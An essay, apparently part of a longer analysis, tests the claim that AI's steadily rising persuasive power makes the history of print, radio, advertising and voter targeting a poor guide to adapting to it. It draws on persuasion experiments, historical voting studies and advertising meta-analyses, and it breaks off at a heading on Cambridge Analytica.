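# AI as a medium whose power to persuade and inform keeps improving

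## The argument that AI, unlike print and radio, keeps improving

People who try to foresee how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect politics and public knowledge often start from older media such as print and radio, because societies have lived with those for a long time and have mostly learned to cope. One objection to this method is that AI changes much faster. A radio set from 1945 carried much the same kind of speech as one from 1935. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released two versions of its model GPT-4o about seven months apart, in August 2024 and March 2025, and the second was better at changing minds. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports that when both versions argued about politics with British adults, the earlier one moved opinion by 8.62 points on a 100-point scale and the later one by 11.76.

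A chatbot runs on a language model, which has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next and writes its replies by repeating that prediction. Developers can increase a model's scale, which is the amount of computation used to train it on general text. They can also change its post-training, the further training that shapes how it behaves, such as how long its answers run or how readily it backs an opinion with facts. The two versions of GPT-4o had the same scale but different post-training, according to *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that helped run the study. A model generation is a newly released model or a major update that replaces an earlier one, so the March version was a new generation even though it kept the old name.

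### Five premises

Contrasts like this one easily lead to the view that we can learn little about AI from the history of older media. The reasoning is as follows.

1. Earlier media had roughly fixed capabilities once somebody had invented them. A press copied text and a radio carried sound, and neither grew much better at changing minds.
2. Societies adapted to those media because the target was stable. Habits and laws took years to form, and they still fitted the technology when they arrived.
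3. AI capability rises with each model generation.
4. AI may come to persuade better than the best human persuaders.
5. Adaptation to earlier media is therefore a poor guide to adaptation to AI.

The conclusion depends as much on the history of print and radio as on AI. If those media also kept changing and societies coped anyway, then having to adapt to a changing medium is not new.

It also depends on how fast people learn, and a toy calculation makes this plainer. Call the distance between what a medium can do and what its audience and institutions are prepared for the adaptation lag. Suppose a new medium arrives with a lag of 12, in arbitrary units, and people close a quarter of whatever lag remains each year. If the medium never changes, the lag falls to 9 after one year, to just under 3 after five years and to less than 1 after ten. Now let the medium gain 3 units of capability every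 year. People still close a quarter of the lag, which is 3 units, the medium puts the 3 back, and the lag stays at 12 for good. In general, if people close a fraction *k* of the lag each year and capability grows by *g*, then

lag next year = (1 − *k*) × lag this year + *g*

and the lag settles at *g*/*k*.

Nobody can measure capability and preparedness in common units, so the 12 means nothing in itself. But the calculation shows that people can adapt to a technology that keeps improving. People in the second case learn as fast as people in the first, and they stay a constant distance behind. Whether that distance is tolerable depends on both *k* and *g*, and AI could raise *k* too, for instance by checking claims for people who don't have time to. With *k* fixed, the lag grows without limit only if the yearly gains keep growing.

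Forewarning also helps. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes an "adaptation buffer", the time between when defenders learn of or anticipate a capability and when malicious actors can use it in practice. AISI thinks strong safeguards on the most capable and most widely used systems can lengthen that time, but not indefinitely, because the cost of building a system with any given capability has historically fallen quickly.

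### Capability, influence and manipulation

Much of the disagreement in this debate comes from mixing up several meanings of "persuasive". Persuasive capability is how far a persuader can shift people's attitudes or actions under test conditions. Influence is the change in attitudes or actions that occurs in the real world, which also depends on exposure. A chatbot that moves people by 10 points but discusses politics with only one voter in a hundred shifts the electorate's average opinion by a tenth of a point. Premises 3 and 4 are about capability, whereas most fears about elections are about influence. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) lists several reports of misuse, including extremist groups using AI to scale up recruitment, but cautions that such cases do not reveal how effective the influence is.

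Authors differ on what counts as persuasion. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) uses the word for giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, as distinct from manipulation, which works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (Linch, 2026), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, uses a much broader definition. It includes lying, emotional pressure, misleading selections of true facts, and attempts to change what people think everyone else believes, and it excludes only crude coercion (a robot with a gun) and crude payment. A claim that AI is a dangerous persuader may therefore be about argument in one text and deceit in another.

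The two are hard to separate in practice. A chatbot might give thirty true facts in ten minutes, all on one side of the question. The reader could in principle check each fact, but would have time to check almost none of them. Simon's definition seems to count this as persuasion, while Linch lists selective truth among the methods to worry about. An experiment that records only the change in attitude cannot distinguish a lie from a sound argument if both move people equally far.

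Epistemic capability, as distinct from persuasive capability, is how well a system finds, checks and explains what is true. From one generation to the next, a model may improve in both, or improve in one in ways that weaken the other. The argument's five premises cover only persuasion, which makes it more pessimistic than it needs to be. Past experience is also a poor guide to a medium that keeps getting better at informing people.

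### How researchers measure a persuasive effect

The figures for GPT-4o are persuasive effects, meaning the difference in average agreement, in percentage points on a scale from 0 to 100, between people exposed to persuasion and a control group. In the 2025 experiments, participants rated their agreement with statements expressing a political opinion. Some participants, chosen at random, then talked with a model instructed to argue for that opinion, and afterwards everyone rated the statements again.

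Take an invented case with eight people and the statement "The government should build more nuclear power stations".

| Group | Ratings before | Ratings after |
|---|---|---|
| Talked with the chatbot | 30, 45, 50, 75 (average 50) | 44, 55, 61, 80 (average 60) |
| Control | 35, 40, 55, 70 (average 50) | 36, 43, 55, 70 (average 51) |

The chatbot group rose 10 points to 60 and the control group rose 1 point to 51, so the persuasive effect is 60 − 51 = 9 points. Nobody argued with the control group, but people may reconsider when asked a second time or answer a little differently. The subtraction keeps that change from being attributed to the chatbot.

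In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had their control group chat with an AI about a neutral, non-political topic. This "active control" removes any effect of merely spending some minutes talking with a chatbot.

Researchers use the ratings from before the conversation to correct for chance differences between the groups. If the chatbot group had started at 52, two points above the other group, and finished at 62, 11 points above it, part of the final difference would come from the higher starting rating. Researchers estimate how strongly first ratings predict final ones and subtract that part. If each extra point at the start goes with 0.9 of a point at the end, the corrected effect is 11 − 0.9 × 2 = 9.2.

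Eight people are far too few. Suppose individual ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, which is plausible for a contested question. With 1,000 people in each group, the estimate has a margin of error of about 2.2 points either way, nearly as large as the gap between the two versions of GPT-4o. If first ratings account for four fifths of the variation in second ratings, correcting for them reduces the margin to about 1 point. Comparing many models and methods this precisely takes many people, and the 2025 experiments had 76,977.

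An effect of 9 points measures how far ratings moved, not the percentage of people who changed sides. Of the four people in the table, one crossed from below 50 to above it, one moved away from exactly 50, and two moved without changing sides. A rating taken minutes after the conversation also doesn't show whether the change will last. Percentages can mislead too, because the increase from 8.62 to 11.76 can be reported as either about 3 points or 36%.

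### Who makes the argument, and who resists it

Writers on AI persuasion mostly defend premises 3 and 4 and do not discuss the history. Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026) comes close to stating premise 3. It attributes AI's advantage over skilled people to the range of its knowledge and the speed of its replies, adds that these are "improving all the time", and infers that future systems will probably persuade better still. The inference is weak for speed, since a chatbot already writes faster than anyone can read. The article also includes a reply from Tom Stafford, a psychologist at the University of Sheffield, who does not dispute the trend but regards it as good news about human reasonableness if facts are what persuade people.

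Linch defends premise 4, arguing that AI persuasion is within the human range today and is reasonably likely to go well past the human peak in the near future. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted in October 2023 that superhuman persuasion would come well before superhuman general intelligence. Burtell and Woodside (2023) give more mechanical reasons in *Artificial Influence*. An AI system can draft many replies and send the one most likely to work, it never tires, and it has no reputation to protect. But this stamina does not rise with each model generation. The first chatbots already had it, much as the first presses could already make identical copies, so premise 4 could be true even if premise 3 were false.

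Beth Barnes's early essay *Risks from AI persuasion* comes closer to making the full argument. Barnes thought that people probably overstated the effects of persuasion through social media, and that evolution should have left humans hard to manipulate. But Barnes also thought it plausible that progress in generating text and video would make short interactions dramatically more persuasive, in which case the mild effects of social media would offer little reassurance about AI.

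Other sources only imply premise 5. Brookings' *Gutenberg's message to the AI era* looks to the printing press for guidance, but warns that the next generation of AI is certain to have effects that are still unknown and that existing structures of government cannot handle. The 2026 paper by Hackenburg and colleagues makes no historical comparison, but its question about whether safeguards can keep pace with persuasive capability only arises if that capability keeps increasing.

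Other authors hold that AI differs from older media for reasons unrelated to improvement. *Slopaganda* (2025) compares AI-made propaganda with pamphlets, radio broadcasts and television programmes, and finds the difference in how messages arise and spread. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, point to long conversations that can shift a person in steps too small to notice, and to the lack of human review of those conversations. These differences would remain even if AI stopped improving. They also reveal a problem with premise 1. Because a chatbot writes its own words, it may be fairer to compare it with a radio and its speechwriters together, and the speechwriters can also improve.

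Some data, though not much, support resistance to premise 3. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no significant difference between model families, but it had only three to five cases per family and could easily have missed one. More of the critics accept that AI is becoming more capable but doubt that this matters as much as people fear. Simon thinks persuading is the easy part, and that it is harder to get someone's attention and to shift a view they already hold. Tadepalli says flatly in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) that success in studies has not carried over to the world. Linch partly agrees, and in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (2026) doubts that AI's lead in experiments extends beyond them.

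A different kind of critic challenges premise 5 by comparing AI with earlier media. The media theorist Jeff Jarvis, in an interview for the World Economic Forum's *The Gutenberg Parenthesis* (2024), sees crucial lessons for AI in five centuries of print. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) calls the technology "more of an evolution than a revolution" and groups chatbots with search engines and social media as platforms that need a single approach to regulation. On that view, AI's nearest precedent is the social media feed rather than the printing press, and feeds have also kept changing.

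Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026) also point out, in *AI is (not) the new*, that a comparison with the press may be a claim about how widely messages spread, the fall of old authorities or the speed of cultural change, and that each implies a different lesson. They separate the consequences of a mechanism itself from those that depend on people's choices. The press itself made thousands of identical copies possible, but the break-up of the Catholic Church also required translations into everyday languages and princes willing to protect the reformers. A stable technology may have made adaptation, the subject of premise 2, easier, but adaptation still depended on people's choices. Qadri and colleagues add that large technical systems start out malleable and harden over time into infrastructure that people stop noticing. If AI follows that course, its present rate of change reflects its early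 stage, and a chatbot of 2026 is best compared with a press of the 1450s or a wireless of the 1900s, not the radio set of 1935.

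## How fixed the printing press and radio were

The press of the 1450s changed very little in its first three and a half centuries. According to History of Information's *Friedrich Koenig Invents the Steam-Powered Platen Press*, a printer in 1810 still worked it by hand and turned out 200 to 250 copies an hour, essentially the same rate as in the fifteenth century. If every earlier medium had changed this little, premise 1 would hold.

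But "fixed" may refer to the machine, to its cost and reach, or to the skill of the people who use it, and the other two can change a great deal while the machine stays the same. Premise 1 is mostly about the machine, though influence depends on all three.

### From the hand press to the printed photograph

The hand press was fast enough while people mainly wanted books. The Encyclopaedia Britannica of 1860 explains that better transport and the great events of the 1790s created a demand for news that printers could not meet. Some printers set the same page in type twice so that two presses could print it at the same time. *The Times* of London had a circulation of about 4,500 in 1814. At 250 sheets an hour, a single press would have needed 18 hours to print just one side of the sheets for one issue.

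Friedrich Koenig's steam press, which *The Times* first used for its issue of 29 November 1814, printed 1,100 sheets an hour and cut the printing time from 18 hours to about four. According to Printweek's *First mechanised press takes Times to the next level*, the paper also no longer had to set pages twice, which saved its owner more than 250 guineas a year, and the new edition looked no different from the old. The owner had it printed in secret because the pressmen had vowed to destroy any machine that threatened their jobs (Age of Revolution, *Koenig and Bauer's steam powered printing press*). By 1848 *The Times* had a rotary press that printed 6,000 to 8,000 single-sided sheets an hour, depending on the skill of the eight people feeding it paper (John Snow Archive, *The Applegath Vertical Printing Press*). After staying flat for some 350 years, output doubled about every 13 years between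 1814 and 1848.

Price and content changed too. In 1833 the *New York Sun* began selling for one cent when most of its rivals cost six. It relied on advertising for revenue and filled its columns with crime and police-court stories, and other "penny papers" soon copied it. From 1844 the electric telegraph brought political news to American towns days sooner than the mail had. In 1880 the New York *Daily Graphic* printed a photograph by the halftone process, which breaks a picture into dots of different sizes so that a press can print it alongside type. Halftones became common in newspapers over the following decades.

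It is hard to say whether advances in printing made print better at changing minds, because nobody ran experiments at the time. Faster and cheaper presses mostly increased how much print people saw without making it more persuasive. Photographs are the best candidate for a real gain in persuasiveness, because a reader may accept a photograph as evidence but see an engraving as an artist's opinion.

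### Eisenstein and Johns on whether the press made texts reliable

Print may also have become better at informing people, though historians disagree about how much of this was due to the press itself. In *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979), Elizabeth Eisenstein argued that print made texts stable, so scholars could correct and extend each other's work instead of hunting for scattered fragments of it. She wrote that "typographical fixity is a basic prerequisite for the rapid advancement of learning" (quoted on the website A Working Library).

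Suppose a scribe copies a table of star positions and gets 1% of the figures wrong. The next scribe copies those errors and adds more, and after ten successive copies nearly 10% of the table is wrong, with different mistakes in every manuscript. A printer who gets 1% wrong puts the same mistakes into a thousand copies. Astronomers in Kraków and Paris can then find the same error on the same page and write to the printer, who can fix it in the second edition.

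Adrian Johns replied in *The Nature of the Book* (1998) that the press guaranteed none of this. Early printers pirated, abridged and plagiarised freely. The Austin Chronicle's review, also titled *The Nature of the Book*, gives two of his examples. The astronomer Tycho Brahe avoided piracy and corrupted texts by controlling the writing, printing and distribution of his own books, which few authors could afford to do. No two copies of Shakespeare's First Folio of 1623 are alike. Johns argues that readers came to trust print because booksellers, guilds and learned societies spent generations building practices that deserved trust. Times Higher Education's *Printing practice done by the book* notes that he was explicitly arguing against Eisenstein.

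Copies of the First Folio differ in many small ways because its printers corrected mistakes during the run and bound old and new sheets together. They still differ far less than hand-copied manuscripts of a long play would, so Eisenstein's claim that print was more fixed than manuscript holds. Johns has the stronger argument about trust, because a reader with only one copy cannot tell from the page whether it is a faithful edition or a pirate's abridgement.

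If Johns is even partly right, print became much more reliable between 1500 and 1800 because of the people around the press, while the machine itself hardly changed. That counts against the broad form of premise 1, although print took generations to improve and a new version of GPT-4o took seven months.

### Radio in the home

Unlike the hand press, radio never stood still for long. The crystal sets of the early 1920s needed no battery but could drive only headphones. Sets with valves and loudspeakers let a whole family listen, and the American networks NBC (1926) and CBS (1927) let one person reach the entire country at once. With pocket transistor radios, first sold in 1954, people could listen almost anywhere. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) reports that Americans owned 1.5 million sets in 1923, 17 million in 1932 and 44 million in 1940.

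Speakers also had to learn how to talk on radio. A politician addressing a hall has to project, but the same delivery sounds absurd in a living room. In his "fireside chats", Franklin Roosevelt spoke as if he were sitting with his listeners. He began the series in March 1933 by explaining plainly why he had closed the banks. Advertisers were learning too, and had begun to measure what worked.

The most successful of those who learned to use radio may have been Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest who started broadcasting from a Detroit station in 1926. He began with sermons and children's programmes and turned to economics and politics when the Depression came. CBS carried him from 1930 and dropped him a year later, so he bought time on individual stations and built his own network. By the mid-1930s he had about 30 million listeners a week. The novelist Wallace Stegner heard "confidential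 intimacy" in his voice, which would have been of little use in a stadium speech.

### Same transmitters, opposite effects

Economists have since compared places with good and poor radio reception to estimate how broadcasts in the 1930s affected votes.

*Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) tracks the rise of the Nazi vote from 18.3% in September 1930 to 43.9% in March 1933. After the Weimar government introduced political news favourable to itself on the radio, support for the Nazis grew more slowly in areas with access to broadcasts. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, and his party took control of radio. In the campaign for the election of 5 March, the last in which other parties could compete, radio instead won votes for the Nazis.

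No one could have rebuilt the national transmitter network in five weeks, so the equipment and its reach were nearly constant. Radio's influence reversed because different people controlled the broadcasts. The reversal is also more convincing than either result would be alone. Towns tended to have better reception than remote villages and differed from them in many other ways, but a permanent difference would have pushed the vote in the same direction both times. Still, Nazi violence during the 1933 campaign may have fallen hardest on the places with good reception. Radio's influence also depended on the audience. Adena and colleagues found that later antisemitic broadcasts worked best where antisemitism had deep local roots and backfired where it had historically been weak.

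In August 1933 the new government lowered the cost of owning a radio by launching the *Volksempfänger* ("people's receiver"), a set meant to bring government broadcasts into as many homes as possible.

Coughlin's broadcasts show a similar reversal. Wang (2021), in *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion*, classified every mention of Roosevelt's name in the priest's broadcasts. In 1933 about 66% of the mentions were favourable and none were hostile. By 1936 almost 80% were hostile and none were favourable, though the transmitters had changed little.

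To estimate the effect on votes, Wang used the location, power and frequency of Father Coughlin's stations to calculate how strong his signal was in each American county outside the South. Simply comparing counties would mislead, because strong signals were more common near cities. Wang therefore also calculated how strong each signal would have been with no hills in the way, and held that figure constant. The remaining differences in signal came from the terrain and were close to random. For example, if two similar counties were the same distance from a station but one was behind a ridge, that county would receive a weaker signal.

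Roosevelt's 1936 vote share was 2.4 percentage points lower in counties where the signal for Coughlin's broadcasts was one standard deviation stronger. Exposure to network stations that did not carry Coughlin had no such effect, so radio listening in general does not explain the result. The effect lasted after Coughlin had left the air, at about 3 points in both 1940 and 1944.

Wang then converted the 2.4 points into a persuasion rate, the share of listeners who changed their vote among those who would otherwise have backed Roosevelt. (This is a different measure from the persuasive effect in the AI experiments.) The steps are short:

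1. One standard deviation more signal raised the share of people who listened regularly by 12.1 percentage points, so each 100 extra listeners cost Roosevelt 2.4 ÷ 0.121, or about 20 votes.
2. Without Coughlin, an estimated 70.7% of voters would have chosen Roosevelt. Only about 71 of those 100 listeners were therefore his to lose.
3. Twenty out of 71 is about 28%.

The first step relies on a Gallup poll from April 1938 that asked people what they remembered listening to before the 1936 election. The poll recorded only their state, not their county. The standard error is 8.9 points, so the plausible range is roughly 11% to 46%.

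In the American Economic Association's interview *Demagoguery on the airwaves* (2021), Wang compares the 28% for Coughlin with an earlier estimate of 11% for Fox News and a usual range of 6% to 20% for news media. These figures give premise 1 some support. If broadcasting had steadily become more persuasive per listener, Fox News around 2000 should have been more persuasive than Coughlin was on 1930s radio, but it seems to have been less so. The comparison is rough, because the elections and audiences differ and Coughlin was an exceptionally talented speaker during a desperate decade, but the choice of speaker appears to have mattered more than sixty years of improvements in equipment.

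The hand press stayed fixed as a machine, and broadcasting's power to persuade each listener may have stayed fixed too. But the cost and reach of both media changed, and so did the skill of the people who used them.

### Whether the target was stable when societies adapted

Premise 2 also includes the claim that societies adapted because the medium stayed fixed. The main English and American adaptations are fairly easy to date, so we can check whether the medium was changing at the time.

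| Adaptation | When it took shape | The medium at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing of books in England | 1538 to 1695 | Hand press, same speed throughout |
| Learned journals | From 1665 | Hand press, news pamphlets already common |
| Copyright | Statute of Anne, 1710 | Hand press, newspapers multiplying |
| Libel law in Britain | Acts of 1792 and 1843 | Hand press for the first, steam for the second |
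| Broadcasting law in the US | Acts of 1927 and 1934 | Sets, stations and networks all growing fast |

The rows on print before 1800 fit the premise, at least for the machine, but they also show that a stable machine achieved little by itself. Scholarly journals appeared about two centuries after Gutenberg, and copyright about two and a half centuries after. Licensing came sooner, but it was a tool of censorship, and Parliament let it lapse. The Libel Act of 1843, which allowed truth as a defence in criminal cases if publication served the public, passed while the press was improving faster than it ever had. Legislators also had to extend copyright as the medium changed, adding photographs in the 1860s.

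Radio is a harder case for premise 2, because the quickest adaptation in the table was to radio, the medium that was changing fastest. Regular commercial broadcasting in the United States began in 1920, and Congress passed the Radio Act in early 1927, when the networks were a few months old and most families had no radio set.

One reason is that the law dealt with the part of radio that did not change. Two stations on the same frequency interfere with each other, whatever they broadcast and however good the receivers are, so a system for allocating frequencies stayed useful for decades. Lawmakers also had experience with the telegraph and with ships' wireless, which they had regulated in 1912. In the adaptation-lag formula, this experience had raised *k*, the fraction of the lag that people closed each year.

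But allocating frequencies does not stop demagogues. The Communications Act of 1934 was in force throughout Coughlin's campaign against Roosevelt. He was forced off the air by a decision the broadcasters' own trade association made in 1939, three years after the election. Literacy may have given some protection in the meantime, since Wang found smaller effects in counties where more people could read. Those counties probably differed in other ways too, but if literacy does explain the smaller effects, a skill that spread because of print helped people cope with radio.

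The stability of radio technology didn't make society's adaptations to it last. By the early 1960s, three right-wing preachers and commentators each had programmes on more than a hundred American stations, according to an account published by the Cato Institute. In 1987 the government abolished the Fairness Doctrine, which had required stations to air contrasting views on public issues, and in 1996 it relaxed the limits on station ownership. Partisan radio networks then grew rapidly, reaching listeners through a kind of receiver that most of them had owned for decades.

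### Orben's cycle of panics

The psychologist Amy Orben offers a different reason to doubt that AI is special: people have thought every new medium was special. She describes a cycle named after Sisyphus, whom the Greek gods condemned to push a boulder uphill forever. A new technology frightens the public, and politicians promise action and pass the question to scientists. The scientists have no theory that carries over from the previous technology, so they start again with crude questions, such as whether the new one harms "children" in general. Before they have useful answers, another technology arrives and the worry moves to it.

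Orben remarks that many parents today would be delighted to find a child listening to a radio play, but experts in the 1930s and 1940s were alarmed by radio. In 1935 Sidonie Gruenberg feared that no lock could keep it out of the home, though she also observed that films, cars, telephones and comic strips had each caught parents just as unprepared. In 1941 the paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film, and compared their habit to a chronic alcoholic's drinking.

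This is as much a problem for premise 2 as for claims about AI. If people usually stop worrying about a medium because they start worrying about a newer one, then some of what looks like successful adaptation is only a loss of interest. Legislators restricted comic books in the 1950s after a psychiatrist blamed them for delinquency. Adolescent aggression remained a problem, and the public later blamed it on video games.

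However, repeated alarm does not show that every alarm was false. If people panic equally over harmful and harmless media, their panic is no evidence of whether the next medium is harmful. Orben herself writes that seriously harmful technologies may not exist yet but that it is "just a matter of time" until they do, and she wants research good enough to recognise one quickly. Her cases also mostly concern children's health and behaviour, which are a poor guide to effects on adult politics.

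People can be right to worry about a medium but wrong about the harm it will do, as happened with radio. While Preston was studying children who listened to too many crime serials, adults were listening to Coughlin. Wang found that cities with one standard deviation more exposure to his broadcasts in the late 1930s were about 9 percentage points more likely to have a branch of the German-American Bund, the country's leading pro-Nazi organisation.

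## A century of improvement in advertising and voter targeting

Roosevelt and Coughlin learned to use radio mostly by intuition, but advertisers of the same period were running experiments. Claude Hopkins, an American copywriter known for his campaigns for beer, toothpaste and breakfast cereal, described the method in *Scientific Advertising* (1923), and advertisers have been testing messages ever since. Advertising therefore does not fit well with premise 1, the claim that earlier media had roughly fixed capabilities. The newspaper page changed slowly, but advertisers tended to get better at using it.

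### Coupons, split tests and A/B tests

Hopkins thought all advertisers should learn from mail-order firms, which used keyed coupons to trace each sale to the advertisement that produced it. An advertiser prints a coupon for a free sample in each version of an advertisement and gives each version its own code, such as a different department number in the return address. Suppose $500 of newspaper space brings in 1,000 coupons under one headline and 1,600 under another. A reply costs 50 cents with the first headline and 31 cents with the second. The advertiser drops the first, writes a third and tests it against the second.

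A comparison of two advertisements is fair only if similar people see both. If one runs in Ohio in March and the other in Texas in June, a difference in response may come from the place or the season. A split test avoids this by dividing a single audience, such as by printing one version in every other copy of the same newspaper. According to Wikipedia's article on *Scientific Advertising*, people cite the book as the original description of both split testing and tracking customers by coupon. Small-scale testing also limited the losses from a bad advertisement.

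Counting coupons showed advertisers what people did, but not why. In the 1940s and 1950s, "motivation researchers" such as the psychologist Ernest Dichter looked for the reasons in long, loosely structured interviews about what soap or cars meant to people. Vance Packard's bestseller *The Hidden Persuaders* (1957) made their methods sound almost irresistible. That year the market researcher James Vicary claimed that messages flashed too briefly to notice on a cinema screen had sharply raised sales of popcorn and Coca-Cola. Like others who sell persuasion, he had good reason to exaggerate how well it works, and five years later he admitted that he had too little data for the result to mean anything.

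An A/B test is a split test run online. Say a shop sends 10,000 visitors, chosen at random, to its existing page and another 10,000 to a page with a new headline. The first group makes 200 purchases (2.0%) and the second makes 250 (2.5%). Chance alone would often produce some gap, but the margin of error here is about 0.4 percentage points either way. The true gain is therefore probably between 0.1 and 0.9 points, and the shop should switch. With 1,000 visitors in each group and the same percentages, the margin would be 1.3 points, and the shop couldn't tell which page was better. The test may take a day, whereas a 1920s advertiser waited weeks for responses by mail.

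Most new ideas do not help. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) cites an analysis of 4,964 website design experiments in which the average effect was almost exactly zero. The effects had a standard deviation of 0.043 standard units, or about 0.6 percentage points on a page where 2% of visitors buy. Designers' ideas did harm about as often as they did good, so testing is valuable because it shows which ones to discard.

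### What more advertising buys

If advertisers have been discarding their worst ideas for a century, we might expect advertising to work much better than it used to. Researchers usually measure how well it works by its elasticity, the percentage change in a brand's sales caused by a 1% change in its advertising. At an elasticity of 0.12, 10% more advertising brings 1.2% more sales. Short-term elasticity counts only sales in the same period as the advertising, while long-term elasticity also includes later sales.

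In 1984, Assmus, Farley and Lehmann published the first meta-analysis of advertising elasticities, which averaged results from many earlier studies. *New and Enduring Empirical Generalizations on Advertising Elasticity* (Sethuraman, Tellis and Briesch, 2011) repeated the analysis with studies from 1960 to 2008. *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman, 2021) newly estimated elasticities for 288 brands of packaged consumer goods in the United States. *Meta-analysis of advertising effectiveness* (Korkames, Stanley and Stremersch, 2025) reanalyzed the published estimates with newer corrections for bias.

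| Study | Short-term elasticity | Long-term elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Assmus and colleagues, 1984 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Sethuraman and colleagues, 2011 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Shapiro and colleagues, 2021 (television only) | not estimated | 0.023 |
| Korkames and colleagues, 2025 | 0.0008 | 0.03 |

Taken at face value, estimates of advertising's effects imply that it lost most of its power while advertisers were supposedly improving. Audiences may have become harder to persuade, or each advertisement may face more competition from others. The early estimates may also have been too high.

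Most of the evidence favours the last explanation. An estimate with a standard error of 0.05 must reach about 0.10 to be statistically significant, and significant results are easier to publish, so imprecise studies are published mainly when they overestimate the effect. Korkames and colleagues found that their 496 short-term estimates had a plain average of 0.09, close to the older figures, but that elasticity rose by 0.019 for every extra 0.01 of standard error. If advertising had no effect and researchers reported only significant positive results, that increase would be about 0.023, so the literature is close to the worst case. Extrapolating the pattern to a perfectly precise study gives the 0.0008 in the table. The 0.09 and the 0.0008 come from the same data, so a change in audiences cannot explain the difference between them.

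Korkames and colleagues also found a rise of 0.00004 a year in the original studies. They put the total at 0.02 over fifty years, but fifty times 0.00004 is 0.002. Sethuraman and colleagues called elasticity "relatively stable" in a working version of their paper but reported a decline in the published one, which suggests that any trend is faint.

The older studies could also mistake seasonal demand for an effect of advertising. A sunscreen maker, for example, advertises in June, when people would buy sunscreen anyway. Shapiro and colleagues first removed stable differences between stores, seasonal patterns and national trends. They then used chance variation in how companies buy airtime. Stations sell as much as 80% of it well in advance, and late buyers take whatever cheap slots remain, so one city may see more of a brand's advertisements than another for reasons unrelated to demand. Two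 thirds of the resulting elasticities were statistically indistinguishable from zero. For more than 80% of the brands, the last dollars spent on advertising in a given week lost money.

Television advertising may still have become weaker. Between 1982 and 1988, researchers ran experiments in which cable systems showed different advertising to randomly chosen households. Lodish and colleagues reported in 1995 that the average elasticity for established products in these experiments was 0.05. Selective publication probably didn't affect that figure or the 0.023 that Shapiro and colleagues found. If the two are comparable, television advertising lost about half its effect in a few decades, possibly because of ad clutter or warier viewers. But each 1980s test covered at most 3,000 households, and the two studies used different methods. Korkames and colleagues found the highest elasticities for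 internet advertising, the newest medium in their data.

Elasticity is also a poor measure of craft. In a simplified version of the model that Shapiro and colleagues used,

log(sales) = constant + *β* × log(*q* × amount of advertising)

where *β* is the elasticity and *q* is how much work each showing of an advertisement does. Doubling *q* raises sales exactly as much as doubling the number of showings, but leaves *β* where it was. Copywriters could have become far better since 1923 without leaving a trace in the table. What a low *β* does limit is how much their improvement is worth. If *β* is 0.023, doubling *q* raises sales by 1.6%, and doubling it five times over, a 32-fold improvement, raises them by about 8%.

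Advertisers also did not use their method as well as they could have. In *That Said, There Are Ways to Reach Your Mass Market* (2011), Gerard Tellis summed up the research by saying that about half of advertising may be ineffective and that advertisers need to test constantly, as Hopkins had advised 88 years earlier. Shapiro and colleagues suggest that some managers do not want to know whether their advertising works, because proof that it loses money could damage their careers, and that others trust the inflated estimates in the literature.

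### From postcards to voter scores

Political campaigns started experimenting almost as early as advertisers but learned more slowly. Harold Gosnell, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, asked whether the national publicity urging Americans to vote in 1924 had made any difference, and wrote in *Getting Out the Vote* (1927) that the only candid answer "is that we do not know". To test such appeals, he had mailed reminders to some Chicago residents and compared their turnout with that of others in the 1924 presidential election and the 1925 city election. It is unclear whether he chose the recipients at random.

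Field experiments on voters stayed rare for the next seventy years. Then Gerber and Green (2000), in *The Effects of Canvassing, Telephone Calls, and Direct Mail on Voter Turnout*, randomly assigned about 30,000 registered voters in New Haven, Connecticut, to receive different non-partisan reminders before the November 1998 election. In-person visits, the oldest of the techniques, raised turnout substantially, mail raised it slightly, and telephone calls did not raise it. Other researchers disputed parts of the analysis, and J-PAL's *The Effects of Canvassing, Phone Calls, and Direct Mail on Voter Turnout* lists a later correction and a replication of the disputed findings.

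Campaigns built models to decide which doors to knock on. American parties keep files on most registered voters, including their age, address and which past elections they voted in. A campaign polls a few thousand people from the file, works out which traits go with supporting its candidate, and uses those traits to score everyone else. A 67-year-old registered Democrat who votes in every primary might score 95 out of 100 for a Democratic candidate, while a young man with no party registration might score 52.

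Such a score helps a campaign decide whom to remind to vote, but it is much less useful for finding people who might change their minds. A voter who scores 52 may be undecided, or may be a firm supporter or opponent about whom the file contains little information. The campaign can learn how that voter would react to a canvasser by running an experiment on similar people, but not by polling.

Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 existing field experiments with nine of their own. Their best estimate is that mail, phone calls and canvassing have zero effect on which candidate people choose in a general election. They guess the same is true of television and online advertising, but have less evidence for it. The older theory that rival campaigns cancel each other out cannot explain these results, because the experimenters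 chose at random which voters to contact, and an opponent who does not know which voters were chosen cannot respond to them alone.

Kalla and Broockman think voters near election day already have a party label to go by and have heard most of what a campaign could tell them. Two other findings fit this explanation. Campaign contact did persuade people in primaries and in votes on ballot measures, where no party label separates the options. It also persuaded people months before a general election, though the effect faded before they voted.

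Working America, a canvassing group, ran experiments early in the 2016 season to find out which kinds of voters responded to its approach, and then concentrated on them. The method worked only in some elections, but in one state it produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than targeting by polls, experience and intuition would have, according to a summary by Kalla and Broockman.

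### Cambridge Analytica and personality targeting

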